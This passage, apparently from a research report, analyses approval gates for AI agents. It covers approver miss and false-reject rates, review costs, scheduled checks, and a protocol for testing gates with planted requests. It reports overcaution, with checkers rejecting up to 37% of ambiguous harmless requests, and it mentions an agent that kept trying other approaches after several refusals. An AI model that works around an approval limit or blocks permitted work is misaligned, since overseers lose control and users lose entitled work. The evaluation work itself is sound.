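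### Finished work and time

An always-correct approver never stops a task. The table shows how likely a task with 20 checked actions is to avoid being stopped at the measured false-reject rates, first if any false rejection ends the task and then if the agent recovers from an assumed 90% of false rejections.

| Approver | β | Task survives, no recovery | Task survives, 90% recovery |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
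| Model approver, ordinary calls | 0.4% | 92% | 99% |
| Claude Code users, upper limit | 3% | 54% | 94% |
| People in Yan's experiment | 6% | 29% | 89% |
| Codex's checker, ambiguous requests | 10% | 12% | 82% |
| Claude Code's checker, ambiguous requests | 37% | under 0.1% | 47% |

Losses are smaller in complete runs than in the column without recovery. Hossain and colleagues tested an automatic monitor that tracked where each file's contents came from and blocked anything it flagged or couldn't assess. With the monitor, one agent completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks instead of 104, and its unauthorised effects fell from 52 to 6. Another agent completed 106 instead of 110, and its unauthorised effects fell from 58 to 7. But when the researchers removed part of the monitor's evidence, its policy of blocking whatever it couldn't assess reduced harmless completion to 76.7%.

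On a second benchmark of 682 tasks, Wu and colleagues found that Caper reduced harmful outcomes from 19.7% to 6.7%, but it also reduced safe completions from 57.4% to 48.6%. Safe refusals rose from 9.1% to 19.1%. Some of the requests were dangerous, so some of those refusals were probably right, and the drop in safe completions probably overstates the useful work lost.

The median decision in Hossain and colleagues' study took 16 seconds with a short prompt and 33 seconds with the linked display, so 100 requests would take a person 27 or 55 minutes. Caper's model approver took about 3 seconds per decision, which adds five minutes to the agent's time per 100 requests. At $60 an hour, a 16-second review costs $0.27. If each review cost that much rather than $1, the human gate in the first comparison would save about $500 over 1,000 actions instead of losing $230. People who click through prompts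 take even less time, but they catch little.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether well-timed checks can save time overall. Their scheduling model compares the cost of a check with the cost of finding an error late. If the last verified step is i and the next check is at step j, the expected remaining time is the sum of

- the time to check step j;
- the probability that every step up to j is right, multiplied by the expected time to finish from there;
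- for each step m where the first error might be, the probability that it is there, multiplied by the time to find it, correct it, redo the work from m to j and finish the task from the last correct step.

The model works backwards from the end of the task and picks the check that makes this total smallest.

In the experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent as it filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took 228.9 seconds on average with intermediate checks, 13.5% less than the 264.7 seconds with a single check at the end. Intermediate checks reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Most participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks.

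People checked the work in both conditions, so this result doesn't show that gating is faster than leaving an agent alone. It may also overstate the time saved in ordinary use, because six of each person's seven trials contained an error, whereas the accuracies used to schedule the checks imply that about a third of runs would have none.

A missed error would be a serious problem, because the scheduling model treats everything before a passed check as correct. A user who later looked for the error would start searching after the step that caused it.

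For model approvers, Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes). This comparison is observational, so users who adopt auto mode may already have been more productive or had more work that suited an agent. More merged code also isn't necessarily better code, since Yu and colleagues found that most reviewers of agents' pull requests became more approving over time. Randomly choosing which teams get auto mode first, and tracking later defects as well as merged code, would give a more useful estimate.

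### The case for an imperfect gate

A gate can reduce harm without catching much if it discourages bad proposals. Suppose an agent or its user becomes more careful because someone will see each request, and proposes eight dangerous actions instead of ten. With the testers' α, 6.9 would run. The gate's benefit would more than double, from 1.4 actions to 3.1, even though the approver's error rate stays the same. But an agent may keep trying after a refusal. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, one practitioner described an agent that tried another approach after several refusals. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the limit.

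Deterrence is more plausible against an attacker who needs many attempts. If an approver has an independent 13.6% chance of catching each bad action and the first rejection shuts the agent down, ten attempts carry a 77% risk of discovery. If instead 13.6% of approvers catch every bad action and the rest catch none, the risk with a single approver stays at 13.6%.

Defenders also value gates for accountability, because they make someone responsible for each decision and leave a record of it. That record is informative only if the approver had a realistic chance of noticing the harm. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose making this a condition of classifying an agent as human-approved. The agent's logs would have to show reviewers taking time and sometimes editing or rejecting proposals. If reviewers accepted everything by reflex,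 the firm would have to classify the agent as more autonomous, even if its settings required approval. This rule seems sensible because it stops a firm from claiming human approval when its reviewers don't assess the proposals.

Rare, severe harm is a stronger argument for the gate. If one action in 10,000 would do $1 million of damage, a gate that catches 13.6% of these actions prevents $13.60 of expected harm per action, far more than a review costs. But $86.40 of expected harm per action remains, so a gate this weak shouldn't be the only safeguard. A careful person may do much better on a few important requests than the testers did on routine prompts, which is a reason to follow Anthropic's advice on reviewing high-stakes production changes in person.

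Better prompts can help people who read them. Hossain and colleagues' linked display reduced α from 55% to 24%. If bad requests were rare, the threshold shift of 0.95 from the luggage searches would raise these rates, and about 86% of bad actions would run with the short prompt and 60% with the linked display. This extrapolation is rough, but it suggests that better prompts would help more than asking less often does in the refitted fatigue model.

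The two remedies also work together. *The Verifiable Action Card* proposes a single tap for actions the user clearly requested and a prominent warning for risky ones. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether an action can be undone. Hossain and colleagues would let an automatic monitor decide the clear cases and send a person only those that lack evidence, along with a note of what is missing.

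### A protocol for the experiment

A fair comparison of gated and ungated agents could follow these steps:

1. Run the same model in the same harness with and without the gate. Include tasks with bad actions and matched harmless ones, as Wu and colleagues did with their safe twins.
2. Pair the runs. Hossain and colleagues replayed one shared sequence of steps up to the first critical action, and only then let the gated and ungated runs diverge. Add some separate runs from the start in which the agent knows about the gate, since shared sequences can't show whether it changes what the agent proposes.
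3. Give each proposed action a fixed random number between 0 and 1. The simulated approver accepts a bad action if its number is below α, and rejects a good one if its number is below β. Where the proposals are the same, raising an error rate then only adds errors, so less of the difference between settings is due to luck.
4. Fix what happens after a rejection, including whether the agent may resubmit the same action and how many refusals end the task. Test at least one agent that resubmits and one that changes its plan.
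5. Vary α and β together. Values of α from 0 to 95% and of β from 0 to 40% cover most of the measured rates. Keep the always-correct approver as one labelled corner of the grid.
6. Set α separately for each kind of danger, and weight the results by harm. One average would hide the gap between the model approver's 11% on clearly dangerous commands and the 54% to 93% that checkers missed on ambiguous ones.
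7. Report where the gate stops paying, as well as the results at one preferred setting.

For the last step, the break-even condition gives the highest miss rate at which the gate is still worthwhile:

α_max = 1 − [(1 − π)βL + c]/(πH).

With the original prices, including $1 per review, the limits are as follows.

| Base rate π | β = 0.4% | β = 3% | β = 10% | β = 30% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2% | 46% | 20% | never pays | never pays |
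| 1% | 89% | 84% | 70% | 31% |
| 5% | 98% | 97% | 94% | 87% |

At a base rate of 1% and a β of 3%, the testers' α of 86.4% falls just outside the limit. Readers who assume different human error rates can look up the result for their own values, which they couldn't do with a single headline result.

As a precedent, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records and sent the agents' less confident answers to a hypothetical human reviewer. They varied the reviewer's success rate from 80% to 100% and calculated the lowest reviewer success rate at which each system would meet its reliability target. Lowering the assumed success rate from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases needing review from 53% to 76%.

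Even the 80% may be too high for a reviewer who approves every answer, because that reviewer is right only as often as the agent. GPT-5.4, for example, was right on 72.8% of all cases, and its less confident answers were probably less accurate. The range should therefore extend down to the agent's accuracy on the cases it sends for review.

### Planted requests and sample sizes

Simulated error rates should be checked against real approvers. Hsu and colleagues suggest occasionally planting harmless but materially wrong proposals among the real requests and intercepting them before they run. The share of planted proposals that approvers accept is an estimate of α. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also suggests replaying near misses from past work. Reviewers with enough time first work out the right answer, and the test then shows whether approvers catch the problem under a normal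 workload.

The planted requests should cover each kind of danger and appear at different points in a session. They should also be rare, because frequent ones would make people more alert than usual. Telling staff about the tests is fairer and may improve their work, but the measured α then applies only while the tests continue.

The number of planted requests needed depends on the question. If an approver catches all 100 planted requests, the true miss rate, α, could still be about 3%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 requests without a miss. Estimating an α near 86% to within five percentage points takes about 185 requests, and detecting a fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% over a session takes about 100 requests early in the session and 100 late in it.

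Estimating π from logged proposals and α from planted requests, then multiplying them, takes far less data than measuring the same effects through final harm. If the base rate is 1% and a gate prevents 13.6% of the harm, an unpaired experiment that measures final harm needs roughly 78,000 actions in each configuration to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Repeated tests of the same scenario or person provide less information than the same number of independent tests. If the attempts were independent, zero successful attacks in 720 attempts would put the success rate below about 0.4%. But if all ten runs of a scenario tend to end the same way, the evidence is closer to 72 independent tests, and the upper limit on the success rate is about 4%.

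Giving each person several planted requests would also show whether everyone is equally likely to miss one or the same people always miss them, which Anthropic's test left open because each tester saw a single command. Suppose 200 people each receive five. About 96 would miss all five if everyone had the same 86.4% chance of missing each one, compared with about 173 if the same people always missed them. At one planted request per 200 real ones, each person would answer about 1,000 prompts, or two weeks' work at 100 a day.
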